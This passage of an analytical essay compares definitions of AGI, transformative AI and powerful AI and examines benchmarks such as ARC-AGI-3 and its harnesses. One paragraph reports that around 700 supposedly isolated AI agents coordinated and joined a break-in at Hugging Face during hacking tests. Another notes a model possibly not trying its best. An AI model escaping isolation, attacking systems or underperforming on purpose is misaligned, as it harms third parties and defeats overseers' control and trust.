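Other differences would remain even if every question were new to the machine. For example, people have to read text with their eyes, while a language model receives it directly. Burnell and colleagues call direct input an easier version of reading, and they propose that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who sees it on a page. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that a person usually needs tools to produce a complicated picture, but they include the task because they consider it a reasonable measure of imagination.

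zxsimon has a more basic doubt. He finds it "weird" to say that language models have cognitive abilities at all, since these are skills of the mind and it is debatable whether a model has one. He accepts that models do things we would call cognitive if a person did them. Burnell and colleagues avoid this question by judging only what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to predict what the system will do next. It doesn't justify the further claim that a system with a human-looking profile thinks like a person.

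Even behaviour can be hard to interpret. In another of zxsimon's games, the model Qwen3-30B found the best move on its third turn but kept testing worse ones until about turn 13, when the rules changed. He suggests that it may have lacked both the working memory to retain what had worked and the flexibility to adapt, but one poor result isn't enough to tell these weaknesses apart. He also worries that a model's performance may depend on the wording of the instructions, or that the model may not be trying its best. A person taking an intelligence test for a job, by contrast, usually has a reason to try hard.

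The scores matter in practice mainly if they predict something outside the test. For people, decades of evidence link test results to success at work. zxsimon points out that there is very little such evidence for language models and says Turn Bench doesn't provide it. Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to real tasks. They predict, for example, that a system that can't plan will struggle with long projects.

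Researchers could give 30 models a full set of cognitive tests and check whether the scores predict which models succeed at real freelance projects. If the memory score predicted success on month-long projects better than the mathematics score did, that would be a good reason to give memory more weight. If no score improved predictions already based on a model's size, the ten domains would be much less useful.

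Until someone does this, low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. If a system fails a test of recalling a phone number after two days, it can't do that task, whatever the test measures in people, and a user knows to write the number down. A high score on Raven's puzzles shows that a system is good at those puzzles, but it is still uncertain how much else the score shows about a machine. Similarly, GPT-5's total of 57% is a fair summary of how much of a long and sensible checklist it completed, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 had 57% of a person's intelligence.

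## Anthropic, transformative AI and powerful AI

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, mostly avoids the term AGI and instead uses "transformative AI" and "powerful AI". Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Powerful AI is a system with a particular list of abilities, including being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

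Powerful AI and transformative AI could each exist without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. If a company built a system with every ability on the list that defines powerful AI, and a court banned it the next day, the system would be powerful AI but wouldn't have transformed anything. A program that can only design materials might count as transformative AI if it came up with a battery so cheap that within 20 years almost everyone had nearly free electricity.

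### Karnofsky's two definitions

In May 2016, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority. Holden Karnofsky, who worked there, wanted a term for the kind of AI that would affect the most people most deeply, leaving aside questions such as whether a machine could be conscious. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defined transformative AI roughly as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution".

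He knew that this left a lot to judgment, so he added a more detailed definition. Under it, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

- It can do everything human scientists would do, without their help, to develop a technology that ends up driving such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, without help and for about what people would cost.
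- It is a technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons that becomes the main driver of such a transition itself.

The description based on jobs closely resembles the definition in OpenAI's Charter, but it specifies some details that the Charter leaves open. It refers to the work people were doing in 2016, so a later fall in the price of office work can't disqualify a system. Either jobs or wages can be used as the measure. The description also limits the cost, so a system that did everyone's work for ten times their salary wouldn't count.

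As Karnofsky points out, neither of his definitions strictly implies the other. The short one is about AI's effect on the world. A system could fit the descriptions based on science and jobs without being used outside the laboratory, because they are about what it can do. He thought that anything that met the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the short one too, but that depends on people using it.

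He meant the term to cover more than AGI does. An AI that read scientific papers, came up with hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enormously while being useless at most other things. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* describes AGI and superintelligence in terms of what a system can do, and transformative AI in terms of its effects on people's well-being, the economy and the power of states.

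Two of the three technical advisers Karnofsky consulted most, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped found Anthropic. The company's mission is to ensure that the world makes the transition through transformative AI safely. *Core Views on AI Safety*, a statement the company published in 2023, says its founders believed AI's impact might be comparable to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions. The mission does not require Anthropic to decide which of its models, if any, is AGI.

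### How large a change counts

Other people soon used "transformative AI" to mean other things. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) compared four definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One required "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", without explaining what made a change radical. Another covered any AI that could go beyond a narrow task but fell short of superintelligence, regardless of its effects.

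They suggest that every transformative change has one thing in common, which is that it is "practically irreversible". They mean that no group could undo it, however motivated, knowledgeable and well funded. Nobody could now abolish electricity, for example, without disrupting hospitals and trade so badly that many people would die. Changes also differ in how many parts of life they affect and in how extreme they are, which gives three levels:

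| Level | Kind of change | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | Irreversible, mainly in one area such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | Irreversible, across most important parts of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | Also extreme enough to radically change measures of human progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

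Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs in the bottom row. An AI as important as electricity would therefore be transformative for Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone but not for him. Open Philanthropy later published a note clarifying that it meant an extremely large change, and that others could legitimately use phrases such as "4th industrial revolution" for something different. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought AI could plausibly reach the narrow level without further technical progress if governments used existing surveillance tools widely enough.

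They also changed what a system has to do to qualify. At every level, a system needs only the "potential" to bring about the change, because nobody can be certain of an effect in advance. It can therefore be classified before the change happens, but doing so requires a forecast.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defined transformative AI as AI that transforms society by "replacing humans" in at least 50% of economically useful work. A collection of narrow systems could qualify, with one program for tax returns, another for X-rays and so on. The definition is close to the Charter's, but "replacing" seems to require that people have actually lost the work to AI, whereas the Charter's "outperform" doesn't.

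### Amodei's list

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the other approach in October 2024. He was writing about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and peace in the first five to ten years after it became good enough, so he needed to specify the point at which those years would start. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, called this level of AI "powerful AI" and gave it six properties:

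- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything available to a person who works remotely, including text, sound, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It does so with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
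- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and do them on its own, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or work together as people do.

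Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" because the number of copies matters as much as their intelligence. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people working without sleep.

In a footnote he called AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype" and preferred "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering". He also thought a science-fiction tone made people take claims about AI less seriously.

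The new term clearly has less baggage, but it isn't obviously more precise. "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" is hard to apply in programming, mathematics or engineering, which have no Nobel Prize. "Most relevant fields" has the same problem as "most tasks" in Google DeepMind's levels. The list is still much more informative than the Charter's definition, because it covers speed, the number of copies and how long a system can work alone, all of which affect how much the system could do.

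Powerful AI is also a very high standard. A system better than the most capable people at everything done remotely would be Superhuman on Google DeepMind's scale for those tasks. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, treats "powerful AI" as Amodei's name for superintelligence. That seems largely right, although Amodei's requirement of superiority in "most relevant fields" allows for a few weaknesses.

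### Changes in wording and date

In March 2025, Anthropic sent recommendations to the White House, which was preparing a plan for AI. The submission (Anthropic, 2025) defines powerful AI with four properties instead of six, leaving out speed and multiple copies, but it still uses the phrase "country of geniuses". A single system that took a week to answer an email could meet the four written requirements, even though it would not fit that phrase.

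The submission also sets a lower standard for intelligence. A system now only has to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, rather than exceed them. Writing is no longer among the examples, and the system no longer has to use a computer better than the most capable people in the world. A government official who read only the submission would probably have imagined a weaker system than the one in Amodei's essay.

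Within six months, the predicted date for powerful AI went from an early possibility to an expectation as people repeated it. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. The submission has it emerging "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its post about the submission, Anthropic wrote that it expected such systems to emerge "in late 2026 or early 2027", and attributed this to Amodei's essay.

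In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei again listed all six of the original properties. He now thought powerful AI could be one to two years away, although it could also be "considerably further out". To explain the dangers, he asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, and to imagine themselves as a national security adviser deciding what to worry about.

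Five months later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". Scaling laws describe how models improve predictably as companies use more computing power to train them. Counting from June 2026, that means mid-2027 to mid-2028. His earliest date had slipped by about a year since 2024, but he had become more confident that powerful AI was coming.

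In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that companies must slow improvements in their models' capabilities so that safety work can keep up. If they follow his advice, powerful AI may arrive later as a result, and a late arrival won't show that he misjudged the technology. He still used the term "powerful AI" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in November.

### Waiting for growth

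Judging whether AI is transformative in Karnofsky's sense requires measuring a change in the world, most obviously in economic growth. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot average world output over about 4,000 years, and the line turns sharply upwards at the industrial revolution. A similar turn caused by AI would be good evidence of a comparable transition.

A steady growth rate of *g* a year doubles output in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. For growth of 3%, that is 0.693 / 0.0296, or about 23 years. Small-sounding differences in the rate soon become enormous:

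| Growth a year | Years to double | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 134 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 259 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 619 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

Amodei has suggested that powerful AI might make sustained economic growth of 10–20% a year possible. An economy growing at 30% a year would quadruple in just over five years.

Growth figures can only show this after it has happened. Suppose a new system raises annual growth from 3% to 30% overnight. A year later, statisticians report that output has risen from 100 to 130 instead of 103. A sceptic could reasonably say that one year of fast growth isn't a revolution, because countries also grow fast after wars or when they find oil. Waiting for output to double would take more than two and a half years. If growth instead rose by two percentage points a year, it would take more than 13 years to reach 30%, and people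 could argue throughout about when the transition began.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give another reason to expect a delay. Technologies with many uses often don't raise productivity noticeably until people have invented other things to go with them. For example, electric motors are much more useful in a factory designed for them.

Laws and business decisions can cause further delays or prevent the change altogether. Amodei says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe. If an AI designed a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2027, patients might have to wait until 2034 or 2035, even though the AI's ability would not have changed. A company might also keep a system for its own use, or charge more than most people could afford. Amodei cites nuclear power and supersonic flight as technologies that worked but had much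 less impact because of regulation or misplaced fears.

A growth test can also give a false positive, because the huge sums companies are spending on datacentres count as output. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he didn't think AI's actual productivity was yet responsible for a substantial part of US growth. He attributed the growth from datacentres to investors who expected AI to pay off later. If they were wrong, spending on AI would still have raised growth for a while, even though AI itself had done little.

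Historians would struggle to say which technology caused a change, even after it was over. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that no technology clearly produced the industrial revolution by itself, and that economists disagree about how much the steam engine mattered. A future economic boom might come from AI, cheaper energy and new trade agreements together.

Measuring growth also leaves out some of what Karnofsky wanted to include. A surveillance system that kept a dictatorship in power permanently could transform millions of lives while making the country poorer. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot countries' capacity to make war as well as their economic output, which would help capture the effects of weapons, but no single number measures every kind of transformation.

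### Testing for a country of geniuses

Testers could in principle check a model against Amodei's list for powerful AI on the day a company finished training it, without waiting to see its effect on the economy. In practice, some items on the list are much easier to test than others.

Intelligence is partly testable. A proof of an unsolved theorem is strong evidence because mathematicians can check it, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that models were beginning to make progress on such problems. He also reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had done better on one of Anthropic's engineering interviews than any applicant in the company's history, but he warned that writing code is only part of a software engineer's job. Testing whether a model can write "extremely good novels" would be harder, since even good judges disagree about them.

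The Remote Labor Index is a reasonable test of remote work. Its top score was about 16% in July 2026. This is far below the standard on Amodei's list, since the index only requires work that a client would accept, while Amodei requires more skill than anyone in the world has.

METR estimated that Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about four hours, meaning that it completes about half of the tasks that take skilled people that long. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Sixteen hours is two working days, so METR can't yet confirm that a model can manage a task lasting weeks. An employer would also expect a smart employee to finish much more than half of her tasks.

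The requirement to control equipment is hard to score because Amodei doesn't specify how well a system has to do it. Even a program that turns a heater on and off controls a physical tool, so a single demonstration is easy. Testers could ask a system to plan an experiment, run it with laboratory robots and deal with a blocked tube halfway through, but someone would have to decide how many such tests were enough.

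Speed is simple to measure. Amodei estimated in 2024 that models could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20 seconds. The number of copies depends on how much computing power the company has, so it doesn't test the model alone. If two companies built equally good models that need the same computing power to run, but one trained its model with a tenth as many computers, that company's training computers could run only a tenth as many copies. Its model might not count as powerful AI, only because the company trained it more efficiently.

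Some evidence of cooperation between copies came from an accident in July 2026, when agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. This shows that large numbers of agents can share information and pursue a goal together, but not that they could run a drug trial or a construction project, where people have to divide up different jobs and notice each other's mistakes.

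An unsigned commentary, *Dario Amodei, The Adolescence of Technology*, thinks models already have the speed in some areas and are making good progress with digital tools. It considers intelligence, long tasks and coordination significant obstacles. It also objects that Amodei's list omits robust generalisation, the ability to cope with situations unlike those in training. His defenders could reply that a system would need this ability to beat Nobel Prize winners at research, since research consists largely of new situations.

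Amodei doesn't say what to call a system that has four or five of the properties. He acknowledges that models have different strengths and weaknesses from people, but thinks this may not matter in the end because models are improving fairly evenly at everything. If he is right, a system will acquire the last few properties soon after the others, but if progress is uneven, it could excel at mathematics long before it can produce usable animations.

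### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic publishes information on how much of its own research Claude does, whether AI is speeding up AI development, and how its customers use Claude, but it doesn't publish a score for powerful AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported results from its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. They could easily be too generous about what counts as leading, and outsiders can't check the work they rated.

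Anthropic also looks for a sustained twofold speed-up in AI development that it can attribute to AI. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic said it hadn't found one.

These results may seem to conflict, but they don't have to. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that part instantly while everything else took as long as before. The remaining work would take 74% of the original time, so the total speed-up would be:

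1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

Even in that very favourable case, research would go only about a third faster. To double the speed this way, Claude would have to do half the work instantly. The real speed-up could be larger if Claude also helped people with the work they still led, or smaller if they spent a lot of time checking its results.

Attributing a speed-up to AI is hard too. If Anthropic trained its next model in half the time, the reason might be Claude, but it might also be 500 new researchers and twice as many chips. Anthropic would have to estimate how fast it would have gone without Claude, just as economists would have to estimate how fast an economy would have grown without AI.

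Anthropic tracks effects outside the company through its Economic Index, which measures how people use Claude. The Index can show, for example, whether accountants are giving Claude more of their work, but not whether accounting firms are producing more as a result. It also doesn't cover the use of other companies' models. Amodei says that governments have data Anthropic lacks, and wants them to track job losses from AI more carefully.

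Anthropic makes all these measurements itself and offers none of them as a test of AGI. The research measures are more closely related to its safety concerns. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help, and a rising share of research led by Claude would be an early sign of that.

### Is it better to define AI by its effects?

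Supporters of the term "transformative AI" can argue that it focuses on the effects governments need to prepare for. A finance minister cares more about whether a third of taxpayers are about to lose their jobs than about whether a machine has good working memory. It makes little difference to her budget whether one highly capable system or many weaker ones cause the job losses.

The term also covers dangers that definitions of AGI leave out. Nuclear weapons permanently changed war without having any intelligence. Similarly, a narrow AI that made it easy to track every citizen or design a new virus could do enormous harm while failing almost every test of human cognition. A government that watched only for AGI might overlook such a system.

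The main problem is that effects come too late to serve as a warning. A finance minister who waited for 30% growth before preparing would have no time left. Some risks could also appear before any economic benefits. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful AI agents with the wrong goals could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A system could do that while its owner was still testing it, and the damage would tend to reduce growth.

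Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone can reply that they ask only for the potential to transform the world, so nobody has to wait for the transformation before classifying a system. This helps, but it may make the definition too broad. Thousands of AI projects have some potential to change medicine or war permanently, and most will fail. Without a minimum probability, such as one in ten, it is hard to say which of them are transformative AI. Google DeepMind also uses potential to assign systems to its levels, but it means the potential to do certain tasks, which testers can check much more easily than the potential to change history.

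Another objection, which Google DeepMind also makes against definitions based on use, is that a system's effects depend on society as much as on the machine. A supporter can accept this, because the term "transformative AI" was never meant to describe a machine's intelligence. Karnofsky used it to decide what to fund, and for that purpose a banned system is less important than one that everyone uses. This answer works less well for a regulator deciding whether to ban a system, because she has to know what it could do if it were allowed.

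A list of abilities is more useful to that regulator, but she may not need every ability on Amodei's list. His proposal for regulation depends on neither powerful AI nor transformative AI. Independent testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model that was too dangerous, even if it lacked other abilities on the list, such as writing good novels.

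## ARC Prize and the efficiency of learning

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines AGI as a system that can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A system with every ability on Amodei's list could fail to meet this definition if it needed a million examples to learn another.

### Skill that money can buy

Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Similarly, a tourist who has memorised a Finnish phrase book may sound fluent in a shop, but she won't understand the shopkeeper when he says something that isn't in the book.

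He therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", which depends on three things besides the skill itself. Priors are what a system knows before it starts on a task. Experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how much the test differs from what the system has practised. In simplified form, the measure is:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience) ]

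The full version also weights the tasks and averages over different courses of training.

Suppose Ana and Ben practise a card game until each wins 60% of their games against the same opponents. Each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but Ana needs 20 units of practice and Ben needs 110. If the generalisation difficulty is 1 for both, Ana scores 60 / (10 + 20) = 2 and Ben scores 60 / (10 + 110) = 0.5. By this measure, Ana is four times as intelligent as Ben, even though they are equally skilled.

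Suppose Ana had spent years playing a very similar game and so started with 110 units of knowledge. Her score would drop to 60 / (110 + 20), or about 0.46, slightly below Ben's. If their opponents always dealt the hands that Ana and Ben had practised, the generalisation difficulty would be close to zero, and so would both scores.

Chollet's units come from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. No general method can find that length, so nobody can calculate an exact score for a real system. Even estimating a language model's priors would be hard, because they include whatever it learned about card games from a large part of the internet.

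*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, raises a more basic doubt. One speaker accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it is all that people mean by the word. A retired judge might take months to get used to a new phone and still see at once what matters in a difficult case. Chollet would call her judgment a skill, a product of intelligence rather than intelligence itself, which is consistent, but anyone hiring a judge would still look for good judgment.

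The measure also has no natural cut-off. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) concludes from this that general intelligence is a matter of degree. ARC Prize sets a threshold by comparing systems with people. Chollet recommended this comparison in 2019, provided that both start from similar knowledge.

### From grids to games

Chollet introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. It and its successor, ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. In an invented example of the same style, the solver sees three pairs of grids, each with a "before" and an "after". In every "before", a few blocks of different sizes float above a grey line. In every "after", the blocks have dropped onto the line and the largest has turned red. The solver gets a fourth "before" and has to fill in its "after" square by square.

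Most people would see the rule quickly. If the largest block was also the furthest left in the first two pairs, they would need the third pair to tell whether size or position mattered. The puzzle requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects stay in one piece when they move. In Chollet's measure, the priors are supposed to be roughly equal for people and machines, and the experience is three examples.

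For a while this was very hard for AI. In an early ARC Prize comparison on ARC-AGI-2, from around mid-2025, Claude Opus 4 had the best score, 8.6%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 6.5%. By September 2026 GPT-6 had reached 95.0%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, a list of scores by date, and GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November.

Much smaller systems improved too. ARC Prize runs a yearly contest for programs that work offline, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. A model with only 76 million parameters (adjustable numbers), trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. By Chollet's reasoning, that may be the more interesting result, since such a small model probably started with far less knowledge than GPT-6.

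ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 squares. According to *Schema* (2026), 25 are public, 55 are semi-private for ARC Prize's own tests, and 55 are private for the contest. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the controls do, which object they are moving and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, described in The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, the player rotates a container and pours paint to match a picture. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine the rules in harder ways.

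### Counting moves

A player's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how few actions it needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system completes it in *a* actions, then:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 1

If the baseline for a level is 30 actions, a system that takes 60 scores 25% and one that takes 300 scores 1%. Because the ratio of baseline to actions taken is squared, pressing buttons at random until something works earns almost nothing. Beating the baseline earns nothing extra, and later levels carry more weight.

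A model's score depends heavily on the choice of baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, published at the launch, describes the baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* described it as the median number of actions among people who completed the level. If the second-best player took 20 actions, the median was 30, and a model took 40, the model would score 25% under the launch description and 56% under the later one.

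ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person can still score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but the scoring rule makes it plausible. If five people try a level, three might finish it, in 20, 30 and 60 actions, while two give up. The median among those who finish is 30, so the five scores are 100%, 100%, 25%, 0% and 0%, an average of 45%. A model that scored near 100% would be well ahead of the average person in this group.

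The test measures efficiency only by moves in the game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the test, lists other resources a learner uses, such as time and computing power, and calls it an "opinionated decision" to represent them all by the number of actions. Counting actions makes people and machines easy to compare, but it can hide large differences in the other resources used. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, so Astra would have been roughly 27 times less efficient than the testers if efficiency were measured in money.

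The count also leaves out what a model learned before the game started. This is a more serious problem because it was Chollet's original complaint about measuring skill. Keeping the games private stops companies from training a model on them, but not from training it on thousands of similar games. Ana's years of practice at a nearly identical card game wouldn't show up in her score.

The jump in scores in July 2026 raised this suspicion. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, almost four times the previous record of 7.78%. ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. It also reports the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 roughly tied with two other models and improved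 much less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Before making a move, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics, but it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on the genre. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one small benchmark and can't show what data Anthropic used.

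### One model, two harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best model scored 0.37%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July, a record at the time. OpenAI was puzzled that the score was so low, since the same model had beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, and it blamed ARC Prize's harness.

OpenAI's models reason privately before they act. ARC Prize's harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some short notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI tried keeping the reasoning and summarising the record when it grew long, a method called "compaction", instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

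Chollet replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a harness must not be custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge about it. He considers general settings that any customer can use fair, as long as testers report them and the cost. An experiment with Duke University shows why he rules out custom harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which a person had built a harness by hand and supplied its knowledge, and 0% on an unfamiliar game.

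Since September, ARC Prize has reported results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's private reasoning between moves and uses compaction. Astra therefore has two scores, 62.7% with Standard and 99.9% with Provider Adapter.

The Standard harness score measures learning and note-taking together. The harness puts a model in a similar position to a woman who is learning a strange board game and loses her memory after every move, but keeps a notebook. She can read "the blue tile opens the door", but she no longer knows why she thought so or what else she was about to try. If she plays badly, she may be learning slowly or taking poor notes.

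With Provider Adapter, a model keeps much more of what it has worked out, as the human testers did, which makes the comparison with people fairer. Standard is better for comparing companies' models with one another, because they all play under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with Standard. That seems reasonable, but it is a stricter requirement than learning as efficiently as a human, since the human testers could use their memories.

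Compaction may also explain part of the gap. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% with Standard and 96.7% with Provider Adapter. If the model did little or no private reasoning at that setting, there was little to preserve, so compaction may have made much of the difference. ARC Prize didn't publish separate results for the two features.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On the same harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for two months.

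Scores have continued to rise since September:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

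The later Standard scores come from Faisal. ARC Prize doesn't name the harness for Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but it is presumably Provider Adapter, because the model scored lower with Standard. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with one harness and Fable 5.2 with the other, so in these results, which model learns best depends on the harness. The Provider Adapter scores are also now too close to 100% to separate the newest models well.

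Another difference is that people see the games as pictures, while models get each frame as text, with numbers for the colours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on ARC-AGI-3. If so, some low scores reflect trouble reading the grid more than slow learning. The Decoder takes the opposite view, partly because Opus 4.6 did so well on the game with the handmade harness. But that harness could have made the grid easier to read, so the result doesn't settle the question.

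### Why a perfect score doesn't prove AGI

With Provider Adapter at its maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to still need fewer actions than AI even after AI learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that this hasn't happened. Models tend to fail completely until they understand a game, and then play it about as efficiently as a person.

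Astra matched people by ARC Prize's measure, but the foundation declined to call it AGI because the games are small and closed. In every game, the same action always has the same effect and the goal is fixed, which isn't true of running a school or looking after a sick relative. Astra may have met the "as efficiently as a human" part of the definition in these games, but the definition covers "any skill a human can" acquire, and 55 games are a very small sample of those skills.

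The 2026 contest gives another reason for caution. Entries run offline on one graphics processor for up to nine hours, and the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3. That is higher than Astra's score with the Standard harness, though the games were different. A modest system built for the contest can evidently do very well, and this is much the kind of purchased skill Chollet warned about.

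ARC Prize needs a criterion other than a perfect score to judge when AGI is close. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the foundation says the series measures the "residual gap" between AI and AGI. This leads to a working rule that AGI is near when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI.

### Has ARC Prize moved the goal?

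A critic could say that the rule lets ARC Prize put off recognizing AGI indefinitely, because no score can count as success if a new test always follows. AI mastered the first version of the test, so the foundation made a second. AI mastered that and then, with the right harness, the third. In July 2026 the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, predicted from the trend in earlier versions that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year, and they did so in about two months. ARC Prize is now working on ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027.

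ARC Prize can reply that its tests have changed but its goal hasn't. Suppose a teacher wants a child to read as well as an adult. Each time the child finishes a book easily, the teacher picks a harder one, until she can't find a page that adults can read and the child can't. Her goal stays the same throughout. ARC Prize also says it made clear when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", so it didn't invent that condition after seeing Astra's score.

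This is a good defence of the tests so far, and it also makes the speed at which models solve them informative. A model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 less than six months after its release, and if models solve each new version faster than the last, the gap is probably closing.

The rule is too vague to determine when the gap has closed, though. It sets no limit on how long people should keep looking for a task that is easy for humans but hard for AI, and one strange exception could delay a declaration of AGI for years. It also doesn't specify which tasks are allowed. Chopping an onion in an unfamiliar kitchen is easy for most adults, so a literal reading would require a capable robot. ARC Prize could address much of this criticism by announcing in advance who will look for such tasks, for how long, and how many they would have to find.

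ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to defend. According to Faisal, it will focus on an "invention gap", using tasks that require new ideas. ARC Prize says it is also exploring how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. These tasks would fit ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which covers any skill a human can acquire, because some people can invent things. But most people have never invented anything important. If ordinary testers also do badly on ARC-AGI-4, a low AI score will no longer identify something humans find easy, and the critic will have a much better case.

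## Forecasting questions and what they count as AGI

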